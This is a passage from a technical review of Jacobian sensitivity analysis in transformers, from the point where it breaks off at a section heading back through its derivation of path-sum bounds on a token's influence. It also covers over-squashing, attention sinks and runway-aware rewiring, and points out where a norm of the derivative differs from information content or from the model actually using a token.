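# Jacobian sensitivity analysis of transformers: what derivatives with respect to input tokens show about information flow

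## What does the derivative of an output with respect to an input token measure?

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a sequence of vectors. Nearly all large language models are transformers. In Jacobian sensitivity analysis, researchers differentiate one of a transformer's output vectors with respect to the vector that represents an input token, and use the size of the derivative to measure how much the token affects the output. They have used this method to study models that miscount or miscopy long inputs, to compare ways of condensing a document into one vector, and to study language models' tendency to neglect the middle of a long prompt. Many of them call the measured size the token's "influence", a word that covers several different claims.

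### The transformer

The models studied are mostly decoder-only transformers, such as GPT, which take in $n$ tokens and predict the next one. The embedding matrix has a row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for the token at position $i$ enters the first layer as the input token state, $v_i^{(0)}$, and each of the $L$ layers then produces a new vector for every position. A token state is the vector for one position at one layer.

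Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, describe a layer with two equations:

$$z_i^{(\ell)} = v_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell)}\, \mathrm{norm}_1\big(v_j^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad v_i^{(\ell+1)} = z_i^{(\ell)} + \psi\big(\mathrm{norm}_2(z_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

The sum is attention. Its weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one over the positions $j \le i$, so attention forms a weighted average of the states at position $i$ and before. The weights come from the states themselves: position $i$ supplies a query vector, each position $j$ a key vector, and the softmax function turns the match between the query and every available key into proportions. Because the sum stops at $i$, attention is causal, which means that nothing flows from a later token to an earlier position. Real layers run several such averages side by side, in attention heads,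 and pass each through learned matrices that the formula leaves out for brevity. (The published formula has $v_i$ inside the sum. That must be a slip for $v_j$, since attention would otherwise carry no content from one position to another.)

The $v_i$ before the sum is the residual connection, which carries the old state forward unchanged, so attention only adds to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a stream, with one vector per position to which each component adds an update. The function $\psi$ is the MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Normalisation brings a vector to a standard scale. This arrangement is called "pre-layer normalisation" because that happens before attention or the MLP acts on the vector. The classic version subtracts the mean of the vector's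 entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and other newer models don't subtract the mean, and divide by the root mean square instead.

After the last layer, the model applies one more normalisation, $y_i = \mathrm{norm}_3(v_i^{(L)})$. The prediction of the next token depends only on $y_n$, the final state at the last position. The model multiplies $y_n$ by another learned matrix to get one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In a 1,000-token prompt, the first 999 tokens can therefore affect the prediction only through $y_{1000}$.

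### The Jacobian block and its size

Change the input token state at position $i$ slightly, hold the others fixed, and $y_n$ will in general change slightly too. The Jacobian block

$$J = \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}$$

is the $d$ by $d$ matrix of the rates of change. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ gives the rate at which coordinate $a$ of $y_n$ grows as coordinate $b$ of the token's state grows. (One can form such a block between any two positions at any two layers. If the output position comes before the input position, causal attention makes the block zero.) For a small change $e$ in the token's state, the output moves by about $Je$, with an error that shrinks faster than $e$ itself. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used this first-order reading when they measured how input tokens affect the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer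 whose attention runs in both directions.

Even in Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with $d = 896$, each block has about 800,000 entries, and a prompt of 2,048 tokens has 2,048 blocks for $y_n$ alone. The usual approach is to reduce each block to a norm, which is the token's sensitivity.

The size of $J$ can be measured with different norms. The operator norm is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector, so it describes the most effective nudge. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare ways of reading a document's embedding out of a transformer. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It describes a typical nudge, because a nudge of length one in a random direction moves the output by a root-mean-square distance equal to the Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention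 Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) uses this norm, but differentiates the logits instead of $y_n$.

Either way, a single number replaces a matrix, and the loss can be serious. Take $d = 2$ and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Under the Jacobian $J$, a nudge of $(0.01, -0.01)$ to the input moves the output by $(0.06, 0.08)$. The nudge has length 0.014 and the movement has length 0.1, about seven times as much. No other direction is stretched more, so the operator norm of $J$ is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07. A nudge of $(0.01, 0.01)$ produces no first-order movement, and neither does a nudge of any other size along that line. The matrix $5I$, which stretches every direction fivefold, has the same Frobenius norm as $J$, $\sqrt{50}$, but its operator norm is only 5. $J$ is therefore more sensitive than $5I$ by the operator norm and equally sensitive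 by the Frobenius norm, even though it has a direction in which the output does not change to first order.

The Jacobian's norm can be computed only for a particular model and prompt, so general statements about transformers need an upper bound on it, which a Lipschitz constant provides. A number $K$ is a Lipschitz constant for a function if any two outputs are at most $K$ times as far apart as their inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) cites the standard theorem that, for a differentiable function with such a constant, the smallest valid $K$ equals the largest operator norm (strictly, the supremum) of the Jacobian over all inputs. Any valid $K$ therefore bounds the sensitivity at every input. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a bound for the whole network, which makes deep networks tractable, but this bound can be very large.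 Twenty-four layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound near 17,000, regardless of the network's actual sensitivity.

Kim and colleagues prove that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. The one-dimensional case shows why. A token whose state is zero attends equally to every position, so its output is the plain average of the states. As that token's state moves away from zero, its output changes at a rate that depends on the variance of the states, which can be arbitrarily large. A constant does exist if the inputs are confined to a bounded region. This is called a local Lipschitz constant, and *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses local constants because no global one exists.

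### One prompt, in a space with few words in it

A derivative describes a function at one point, which here is an entire prompt. Changing another token changes the attention weights and normalisations, and so changes $J$. A statement about a model in general therefore requires some kind of averaging. For example, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) averages the Jacobian norm over 200 question-answering sequences of 2,048 tokens each.

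The other difficulty is that tokens are discrete. The nudge $e$ is a vector in a continuous $d$-dimensional space, but the vocabulary occupies only isolated points in that space, one for each row of the embedding matrix. A state very close to "cat" but not equal to it corresponds to no text. Replacing "cat" with "dog" is a jump between two of these points, and the linear approximation can be inaccurate over a jump. For example, the function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and 1. At $x = 5$ its slope is about 0.00018, so the linear approximation predicts that moving to $x = -5$ will lower the output by about 0.002. The output actually falls by almost 2, roughly a thousand times as much.

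Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, gradient saturation, among the known faults of gradient-based methods and describe alternatives. The integrated gradients method averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, so a near-zero derivative at the actual input affects the result less. Perturbation methods delete or alter the token, run the model again, and measure how much the prediction changes, without using a derivative.

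### From recurrent networks to graphs to transformers

Researchers first paid attention to the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one because of a problem in training recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries what it has read in a single state. The derivative of its state at step $t$ with respect to its state at step $k$ is a product of $t - k$ Jacobians, one for each step between. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012), which extends a 1994 analysis by Bengio and others, shows that if every factor has a norm of at most $\eta < 1$, the product has a norm of at most $\eta^{t-k}$. With $\eta = 0.9$ and 50 steps, this bound is about 0.005. This shrinkage is called the vanishing gradient problem, and it prevents the network from learning connections between events far apart, because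 the error signal used in training is multiplied by the same product.

A related issue arises in graph neural networks, which keep a vector for each node of a graph, such as an atom in a molecule. Each layer updates a node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, so a signal needs $r$ layers to cross $r$ edges. In *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, Alon and Yahav (2020) pointed out that the number of nodes within $r$ edges can grow exponentially with $r$, while the receiving vector stays the same size. They called the resulting loss of information over-squashing and compared it to the older bottleneck in recurrent networks, where the number of inputs grows only linearly.

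In their main test, a model had to give the root of a binary tree the label of the correct leaf. At depth 4, with 16 leaves, a graph convolutional network reached 70 per cent accuracy on its training data. At depth 5, no architecture they tried could fit the training data perfectly. They had no direct measure of over-squashing in existing models, so they connected every pair of nodes in the last layer and checked whether results improved. On a benchmark of molecular properties, the error rate fell by 42 per cent. These results all concern performance and involve no derivatives.

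In *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021) proposed the Jacobian of one node's state with respect to a distant node's input as the formal measure of over-squashing. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) had already summed the absolute values of this Jacobian's entries in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* and called the sum an "influence score". Topping and colleagues added a bound that ties the derivative to the shape of the graph. In a binary tree, the graph's share of that bound falls threefold with each further edge and is 1/162 at five edges. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis from single numbers to vectors and split the bound into a factor for the model (its width, weights and nonlinearity) and a factor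 for the graph. It found that a wider network can offset a graph prone to over-squashing, but becomes more sensitive everywhere.

*Position* (2026), a sceptical review of over-squashing, points out that the term now has several definitions. Work on language models adopted the Jacobian definition. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), which applies ideas from graph networks to transformers, reports that researchers typically consider it the most faithful measure of over-squashing.

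In 2024, Barbero and colleagues extended this analysis from graph neural networks to transformers by treating causal attention as a weighted directed graph. The positions are its nodes, and an edge of weight $\alpha_{ij}$ leads from each position $j$ to every position $i$ at or after it. With three layers and five tokens, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last position, but only one from the last token. They replace the derivative between two nodes with the sensitivity of $y_n$ to $v_i^{(0)}$ and bound it by a weighted sum over the routes.

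The results for graphs do not carry over directly to transformers. In Alon and Yahav's trees, much of the difficulty came from distance, and Di Giovanni and colleagues count all-to-all attention among the remedies because it puts every pair of nodes one step apart. In a decoder-only transformer, every earlier token is also one step from the last position. The many other signals arriving at that position can still squash a token's signal, and each signal's share depends on attention weights that the prompt determines.

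### What "influence" can mean

Di Giovanni and colleagues infer from a small derivative that "messages have not been propagated effectively", and the literature on transformers often reasons the same way. This inference needs care because "token $i$ influences the output" can mean at least three things. It can mean that a small change to the token's state would change the output. It can mean that the output contains information about the token, so that someone who saw only $y_n$ could identify the token at position $i$ more accurately than by guessing. It can also mean that the model uses the token, in the sense that its prediction depends on having that token there.

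The norm of the Jacobian block measures, to first order and at one prompt, how strongly a small change in the input can affect the output. The two-by-two matrices above show that this differs from how much information about the input reaches the output. The matrix $J$ has a norm of 7.07, but it removes any difference between two inputs that lies along $(1, 1)$. Dividing $5I$ by 1,000 reduces its norm to 0.005, but in exact arithmetic, multiplying the output by 200 still recovers the input exactly. Real models round their numbers, so a weak enough signal does disappear. How weak depends on the precision of the arithmetic and on what else is in the vector, and the norm measures neither.

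Brunner and colleagues measured both the sensitivity of BERT's hidden states to input tokens and how well those tokens could be identified from the states. In the last layer, the token at a given position accounted for a median of 10.7 per cent of the total sensitivity of the state there. A linear map and a nearest-neighbour search could identify the original token from that state 93 per cent of the time. The two figures are compatible because the average sequence had 58 tokens, which makes 10.7 per cent about six times an equal share, and the search only had to pick the right token from those in the same sequence. But the second figure cannot be derived from the first. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) nevertheless describes this gradient measure as quantifying "how much information from each input token is contained" in a hidden state.

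The derivative of $y_n$ does not show whether the model uses the token in its prediction. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so if a small change to the token moves $y_n$ in a direction that raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, however large the movement. $y_n$ can also contain information that doesn't affect the prediction. The natural test of use is to remove or replace the token, and some authors do this as well as computing the derivative. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) checks its theory against both gradients and the effect of blanking out tokens. In that theory, "influence" is an entry in a product of matrices that models how attention and residual connections pass signals along, not a derivative of the network. Chowdhury uses "influence" for the Jacobian norm,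 but states explicitly that the norm does not directly measure retrieval accuracy, which is how often a model finds and reports the right item from its prompt.

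## How is the bound on one token's influence derived?

Barbero and colleagues derived an upper bound on one token's influence as a weighted sum over routes. Each route contributes a product with one factor per layer, and the factors depend on the attention weights. The bound offers an explanation for why one token scores higher than another, which a list of sensitivities doesn't provide.

### Assumptions

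A small change to a token affects both the content it sends to other positions and the attention weights. Barbero and colleagues treat the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ as fixed and count only the change in content. This drops a term from the derivative, so the bound strictly holds only for a transformer whose attention weights don't respond to the change, and a real model's sensitivity can exceed it. They note that the derivation would also work without fixing the weights, but the result would be much harder to read.

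They also replace every normalisation layer with a constant: $\beta_1$ for the one before attention, $\beta_2$ for the one before the MLP, and $\beta_3$ for the one after the last layer. The 2024 paper says only that these constants "summarise the effect" of normalisation. Ding and colleagues, who rework the proof, state that it needs the derivative of each normalisation layer to have norm at most $1/\beta$. The MLP $\psi$ has a Lipschitz constant $\sigma$, so its derivative has norm at most $\sigma$.

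The derivation uses the operator norm. The norm of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of their norms. The Frobenius norm has both properties too, but the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection in what follows, has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{d}$ and an operator norm of 1. With the Frobenius norm and $d = 896$, the residual connection would enter the bound as about 30 instead of 1.

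### One layer

Take a single layer and ask how the new state at position $j$ depends on the old state at position $i$, where $i \le j$. Attention and the residual connection come first. With the weights frozen, the derivative of $z_j$ with respect to $v_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_{ji}\, D\mathrm{norm}_1(v_i) + \delta_{ji} I$$

where $D$ denotes a derivative and $\delta_{ji}$ is 1 if $j = i$ and 0 otherwise. The first term is the content that attention carries from $i$ to $j$. The second is the residual connection, which only links a position to itself. The norm of the whole expression is at most $\alpha_{ji}/\beta_1 + \delta_{ji}$.

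The MLP then acts on $z_j$ alone, and a residual connection goes around it as well. The derivative of this step is the identity plus the derivative of $\psi(\mathrm{norm}_2(z_j))$, so its norm is at most $1 + \sigma/\beta_2$. Multiplying the two bounds gives

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(\ell+1)}}{\partial v_i^{(\ell)}} \right\| \le \left( \frac{\sigma}{\beta_2} + 1 \right) \left( \frac{\alpha_{ji}}{\beta_1} + \delta_{ji} \right)$$

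Suppose all the constants are 1 and a token receives an attention weight of 0.1 from both its own position and a later one. The bound is then 2.2 at its own position and 0.2 at the later one, an elevenfold difference that comes entirely from the residual connection.

### From one layer to many

In a two-layer model, the input token at position $i$ can affect the final state at $n$ through any first-layer state between them. The chain rule therefore gives a sum over the intermediate position $k$, in which each term is the block from $i$ to $k$ followed by the block from $k$ to $n$. Repeating the step for $L$ layers gives

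$$\frac{\partial v_n^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} = \sum_{i \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le n} \frac{\partial v_n^{(L)}}{\partial v_{k_{L-1}}^{(L-1)}} \cdots \frac{\partial v_{k_2}^{(2)}}{\partial v_{k_1}^{(1)}}\, \frac{\partial v_{k_1}^{(1)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}$$

Each term is a path. A path names one position at each level between the input and the output, so $L$ layers require $L-1$ intermediate positions. It can stay where it is or move to a later position, but it can never move back. The number of paths from $i$ to $n$ is the binomial coefficient

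$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$$

which is always 1 for the last token. For the first token of a 2,048-token prompt in a 24-layer model, it is about $6 \times 10^{53}$.

The formula is exact up to this point, and it doesn't need frozen attention if the blocks are the true derivatives of each layer. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to bound how strongly the model's logits for one target token depend on each earlier position's state. The square of that dependence is at most the square of a sum over paths, whose terms have the norms of the true blocks as factors. Because it uses the true blocks, the bound holds for a real network at a given prompt. But the attention weights no longer appear in it explicitly, so it can't show how a pattern of attention limits a token's influence.

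Barbero and colleagues take the norm of the path sum and insert the one-layer bound for every block. The final normalisation contributes another factor of $1/\beta_3$. With $\bar\alpha_{ji}^{(\ell)} = \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell)}/\beta_1^{(\ell)} + \delta_{ji}$, the result is

$$\left\| \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C \sum_{i \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le n} \bar\alpha_{n,k_{L-1}}^{(L-1)} \cdots \bar\alpha_{k_2,k_1}^{(1)}\, \bar\alpha_{k_1,i}^{(0)}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\beta_3} \prod_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \left( \frac{\sigma^{(\ell)}}{\beta_2^{(\ell)}} + 1 \right)$$

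The 2024 paper prints this sum with $L$ intermediate positions, one too many, and the constants in its theorem statements differ from those in its proof. The constants above come from the proof. The full statement in the appendix has $\sigma^L$ in place of $C$, which cannot be right. If the MLPs had constant outputs, $\sigma$ and therefore the bound would be zero, but the residual connections would still carry the token's signal to the output.

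### The bound as a matrix entry

The $10^{53}$ paths are too many to add one at a time, but matrix multiplication can sum them all together. For each layer, the numbers $\bar\alpha_{ji}^{(\ell)}$ form an $n$ by $n$ matrix, with the receiving position as the row and the sending position as the column. Multiplying two such matrices sums over the position in between, as the chain rule does. The sum over all paths is therefore the entry in row $n$ and column $i$ of the product of the $L$ matrices.

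Ding and colleagues add a rescaling that makes the result easier to interpret. Each row of attention weights sums to 1 and the residual connection adds another 1, so each row of $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ sums to $r_\ell = 1 + 1/\beta_1^{(\ell)}$. Dividing by $r_\ell$ gives the mixing matrix for one layer:

$$M^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{r_\ell}\, \bar\alpha^{(\ell)} = \frac{\Lambda^{(\ell)} + \beta_1^{(\ell)} I}{1 + \beta_1^{(\ell)}}$$

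Here $\Lambda^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix of attention weights. The mixing matrix is a weighted average of attention and "stay where you are", and $\beta_1$ sets the proportions. Its rows sum to 1, and it is lower-triangular because nothing flows backwards. A product of such matrices has the same two properties. (The division assumes that $\beta_1$ is the same at every position in the layer. Real normalisation scales each state by its own size, so one has to take the smallest value that occurs.)

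With all the constants collected in front, the bound becomes

$$\left\| \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le K_L\, A_{ni}, \qquad A = M^{(L-1)} \cdots M^{(0)}, \qquad K_L = C \prod_{\ell=0}^{L-1} r_\ell$$

$K_L$ depends on the model and its depth but not on $i$, and it can be enormous. $A_{ni}$ is token $i$'s share, and the shares of all $n$ tokens add up to 1. Consider a random walk that starts at position $n$ after the last layer. At each layer it moves to an earlier position or stays put, with the probabilities in the current row of $M^{(\ell)}$. $A_{ni}$ is the probability that the walk ends at input token $i$. Ding and colleagues also need the rest of the matrix $A$, because they study embeddings that average all the final states too.

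Because the shares add up to 1, raising one token's share lowers the total left for the others. This tradeoff applies only to the bound, since the sensitivities themselves have no fixed total and can all rise or fall together in a real network.

### Three tokens and two layers

Take three tokens, two layers, all constants equal to 1, and uniform causal attention, which means that each position spreads its attention equally over itself and everything before it. The attention matrix in both layers has rows $(1, 0, 0)$, $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ and $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Averaging it with the identity matrix gives the mixing matrix

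$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row of $M^2$ contains the three tokens' shares. They break down by path as follows:

| Input token | Position after layer 1 | Product of weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 × 1/6 | 12/72 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 × 1/6 | 3/72 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/6 × 2/3 | 8/72 |
| 2 | 2 | 3/4 × 1/6 | 9/72 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/6 × 2/3 | 8/72 |
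| 3 | 3 | 2/3 × 2/3 | 32/72 |

The totals are 23/72 for token 1, 17/72 for token 2 and 32/72 for token 3. Multiplying them by $K_L$, which is 16 here, gives sensitivity bounds of about 5.1, 3.8 and 7.1.

Token 3 has the largest share even though it has only one path, while token 1 has three and token 2 has two. Token 3's path stays at position 3 in both layers, so the residual connection increases its weight each time. Every path from the other two tokens has to move at least once, and each move multiplies the path's weight by 1/6 or 1/4.

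In interpreting the bound, Barbero and colleagues use the larger number of paths from early tokens to explain why Gemini 1.5 copied the first digit of a long string more reliably than the last. They write that attention preserves the last token only if the attention from position $n$ to itself is large in every layer. That is true of attention alone, but their bound adds 1 to that attention weight for the residual connection. The last position's path to itself would therefore have a weight of 1 in every layer even if its attention to itself were zero.

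The ranking also depends on depth. With a third identical layer, the shares become about 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, so token 1 now has the largest. It has six paths, compared with one for token 3, whose share has shrunk by another factor of 2/3. Early tokens can therefore have the largest shares, depending on the number of layers, the attention weights and $\beta_1$.

### Several attention heads

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, extend the bound to $H$ heads. Head $h$ has its own weights $\alpha_{ji}^{(h)}$ and multiplies the states by its own matrix $W^{(h)}$. The layer then joins the heads' outputs end to end, multiplies the long vector by another matrix $W$, and adds the residual. The paper leaves out normalisation to keep the notation short, and it freezes attention as before. For one layer, the proof arrives at

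$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(\ell+1)}}{\partial v_i^{(\ell)}} \right\| \le (\sigma + 1) \left( \|W\| \max_h \|W^{(h)}\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ji}^{(h)} + \delta_{ji} \right)$$

The chain rule over layers works as it did for one head. The path weights become $\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(h)} + \delta_{ji}$, and a constant $C_{\max}^L$ multiplies the sum. The printed theorem puts the residual term $\delta_{ji}/H$ outside the sum over heads, but the proof puts it inside, where its $H$ copies add up to $\delta_{ji}$. The proof's version is correct, because if the attention heads and MLPs in every layer output zero, each state passes through unchanged and its sensitivity to its own input is exactly 1. In that case, the printed theorem could put the bound near $H^{-L}$, which is too small when there are multiple heads.

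Each row of path weights now sums to $H + 1$ instead of 2, so the bound grows with the number of heads as well as with depth. Barbero and colleagues conclude that larger models have a greater need to limit sensitivity. But part of this growth arises only because the proof adds the norms of the heads' contributions. The heads' outputs are concatenated, so their combined norm is at most the square root of the sum of their squared norms. In Llama 3.1 405B, which has 128 heads per layer, using this would reduce a factor of 128 to about 11 if all heads contributed equally. Ding and colleagues avoid the issue by absorbing the heads' matrices into the constants, so the rows of the mixing matrix still sum to 1.

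The 2025 paper applies the multi-head bound to attention sinks. Many heads put most of their attention on the first position, which usually holds a marker for the start of the text. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80 per cent of its attention there. In the three-token example, suppose position 2 gives 0.9 of its attention to position 1, and position 3 gives 0.8 to position 1 and 0.1 each to position 2 and itself. After two layers, token 2's share of the bound is 0.055, down from 0.24 with uniform attention. The first token's share doubles to 0.64, but nothing perturbs that token if it is the same marker in every prompt. On this account, sinks keep the other tokens' states from mixing too much.

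To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and compared Gemma 7B's internal states before and after. The change affected the other states much more without the start marker. That fits the bound, but removing the marker may also disrupt the model in other ways. In one of the paper's own small models, always trained with the marker first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

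### Any two positions, any two layers

Nothing in the derivation requires the path to start at the input or end at the last position. In *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, Lee and Clark (2026) state the bound for a source at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ and a destination at position $j$, $r$ layers later:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(\ell+r)}}{\partial v_i^{(\ell)}} \right\| \le C^r \Big[ \big(I + \Lambda^{(\ell+r-1)}\big) \cdots \big(I + \Lambda^{(\ell)}\big) \Big]_{ji}$$

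They also freeze attention, and their constant $C$ absorbs the normalisation, the MLP and the value matrices. They prove the bound by induction on $r$. For $r = 0$, the derivative is the identity if the two positions are the same and zero otherwise. Each further layer multiplies the previous bound by $C(I + \Lambda)$. Setting $\ell = 0$ and $r = L$ recovers the earlier bound, with $\beta_1$ set to 1 or absorbed into $C$.

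Lee and Clark are interested in what happens between two positions. They call the set of indirect paths from one token to another its "runway". Multiplying out the last factor, $I + \Lambda^{(\ell+r-1)}$, splits the bound into a part that was already at position $j$ and a part that attention brings in:

$$\sum_{w \le j} \Lambda_{jw}^{(\ell+r-1)} \Big[ \big(I + \Lambda^{(\ell+r-2)}\big) \cdots \big(I + \Lambda^{(\ell)}\big) \Big]_{wi}$$

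The attention weights at position $j$ determine how much it receives from each position $w$. But the state at $w$ already contains information that arrived from $i$ in earlier layers, and the attention weight scales that whole state without separating its sources. Position $j$ can therefore reduce its direct attention to token $i$ and still receive that token's content through other positions.

From this they argue that redundant content builds up, a process they call "runway cascade". Suppose that all the states that position $j$ can attend to contain the same extra component. That component adds the same amount to every attention score in the row, so the softmax weights don't change. Because the weights sum to 1, the weighted average passes the component on in full.

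The algebra is correct, but the conclusion that shared content "must persist" is too strong. In the proof, the shared component is multiplied by the value matrix, which can shrink or remove it. The argument also leaves out the MLP and normalisation, which Lee and Clark acknowledge can change the result. It doesn't show that the shared content is useless to the model, either.

Their remedy, runway-aware rewiring, alters the attention weights. For a position $d$ and an earlier position $m$, the model takes the dot product of one head's value vectors at $d-1$ and $m$, scales it, and passes it through a sigmoid to get a number $r_{dm}$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the attention weight from $d$ to $m$ by $1 - r_{dm}$ and rescales the row so that it sums to 1 again. The idea is that the state just before $d$ summarises the information that has already arrived, so a token that closely resembles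 that state needs less direct attention. The method does not reduce $d$'s attention to itself, its immediate predecessor or the first token, and it adds no parameters.

Lee and Clark trained standard and rewired transformers with 50 million to 750 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. At the training length of 1,024 tokens, the rewired models' validation loss was only about 0.02 lower. On five reasoning benchmarks, the largest rewired model scored 0.1 to 1.5 points higher than the standard one on four and 0.9 lower on the fifth. The gains were larger on texts longer than those in training. In one test, the 450-million-parameter models had to repeat a five-digit number hidden in ordinary text. At 1,280 tokens, the standard model succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time and the rewired one more than 60 per cent. At 1,216 tokens, the standard model did worst when the number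 was in the middle of the text, while the rewired model showed no such dip. Rewiring reduced training speed by 31 per cent and speed in use by 10 per cent, and increased memory use by 14 per cent.

These results show that the change helps small models on long inputs. They support the theory behind it less strongly, because the experiments compare losses, retrieval and the distinctness of token states, but not the Jacobians that the theorem bounds. The mechanism is also less certain because the models did about as well when Lee and Clark replaced the preceding state with an average of all earlier states. But they could rule out that the method merely makes attention fade with distance, because a standard transformer with a built-in fade of that kind had a higher loss than the rewired one.

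### Why the sum is only a ceiling

All these versions replace matrices with their norms, which have no sign or direction, so contributions that cancel in the real network add up in the bound.

A small example shows how. Take two tokens and two layers, with a single number for each state and no MLP or normalisation. Position 1 can attend only to itself, and position 2 splits its attention equally between the two positions. Let the value matrix in the first layer be the number 1 and in the second layer −0.4. There are two paths from token 1 to the final state at position 2:

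- The signal stays at position 1 in the first layer, where attention and the residual connection double it. It moves to position 2 in the second layer with a factor of 0.5 × −0.4. The product is −0.4.
- The signal moves to position 2 in the first layer with a factor of 0.5. It stays there in the second layer, where the residual connection contributes 1 and attention contributes −0.2. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

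The derivative is exactly zero because the second layer cancels the first layer's contribution, but the sizes of the two paths still add up to 0.8. The one-layer bound is even looser, at 1.0, because it also ignores the opposite signs of attention and the residual connection on the second path and uses a factor of 1.2 there instead of 0.8.

Directions are lost in a similar way along a single path. The norm of a product reaches the product of the norms only if the direction that the first matrix stretches most comes out pointing along the direction that the second matrix stretches most. Take

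$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

$P$ and $Q$ each have norm 3, so the bound on the norm of $QP$ is 9. But $QP$ multiplies every vector by 0.3, so the bound is 30 times too large after two layers, and a path through a real model has dozens of layers.

A low ceiling therefore guarantees low sensitivity, as long as the assumptions hold, but sensitivity can also be low when the ceiling is high. So a token with a ceiling of 3.8 may affect the output more than one with a ceiling of 7.1.

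*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) measures how far real layers line up by computing Jacobian blocks in more than 30 trained language models and comparing the directions that different layers stretch most. These directions partly agreed from layer to layer in trained models but not in untrained ones, and during training the agreement became strongest between neighbouring layers. For blocks that link two different tokens, the strength of the agreement varied from one pair of tokens to another.

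Aubry and colleagues report that the layers of a trained model align with one another, but mainly input directions with input directions and output directions with output directions. The bound is tight only if the output direction of each layer matches the input direction of the next, and their finding doesn't imply that. Their Jacobians also leave out the residual connection, which supplies much of the weight on every path that stays at the same token position.

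## What do the Lipschitz and normalisation constants do?

The bound on a token's sensitivity is its share $A_{ni}$ multiplied by $K_L$, which collects the constants:

$$K_L = \frac{1}{\beta_3} \prod_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^{(\ell)}}{\beta_2^{(\ell)}}\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta_1^{(\ell)}}\right)$$

Each layer contributes two brackets. The 1 in each bracket comes from a residual connection, and the other term comes from the MLP or from attention. If every constant is 1, each bracket equals 2 and $K_L = 4^L$. At 32 layers, a common depth for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Ding and colleagues say themselves that $K_L$ typically grows with depth, often exponentially. (A result about infinitely deep transformers avoids the problem by setting $\beta_3$ to $4^L$, which cancels the growth exactly.)

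In a 2,048-token prompt, the average share is 1/2,048, so the average bound at 32 layers is about $9 \times 10^{15}$. The bound guarantees a sensitivity below 1 only for tokens whose share is below $5 \times 10^{-20}$. It therefore rules out almost no values of absolute sensitivity.

The bound can still be used to compare positions. $K_L$ is the same for every token, so the ratio of two tokens' bounds is the ratio of their shares, however large $K_L$ is. But this works only if the constants are the same at every position. $\beta_3$ meets this condition within one prompt, because every path ends at the last position and passes through the same final normalisation. The other two normalisations act at the positions along a path, $\mathrm{norm}_1$ where attention takes a state as input and $\mathrm{norm}_2$ where the MLP updates one, so two paths through different positions can be scaled by quite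 different factors.

### The MLP constant and the missing matrices

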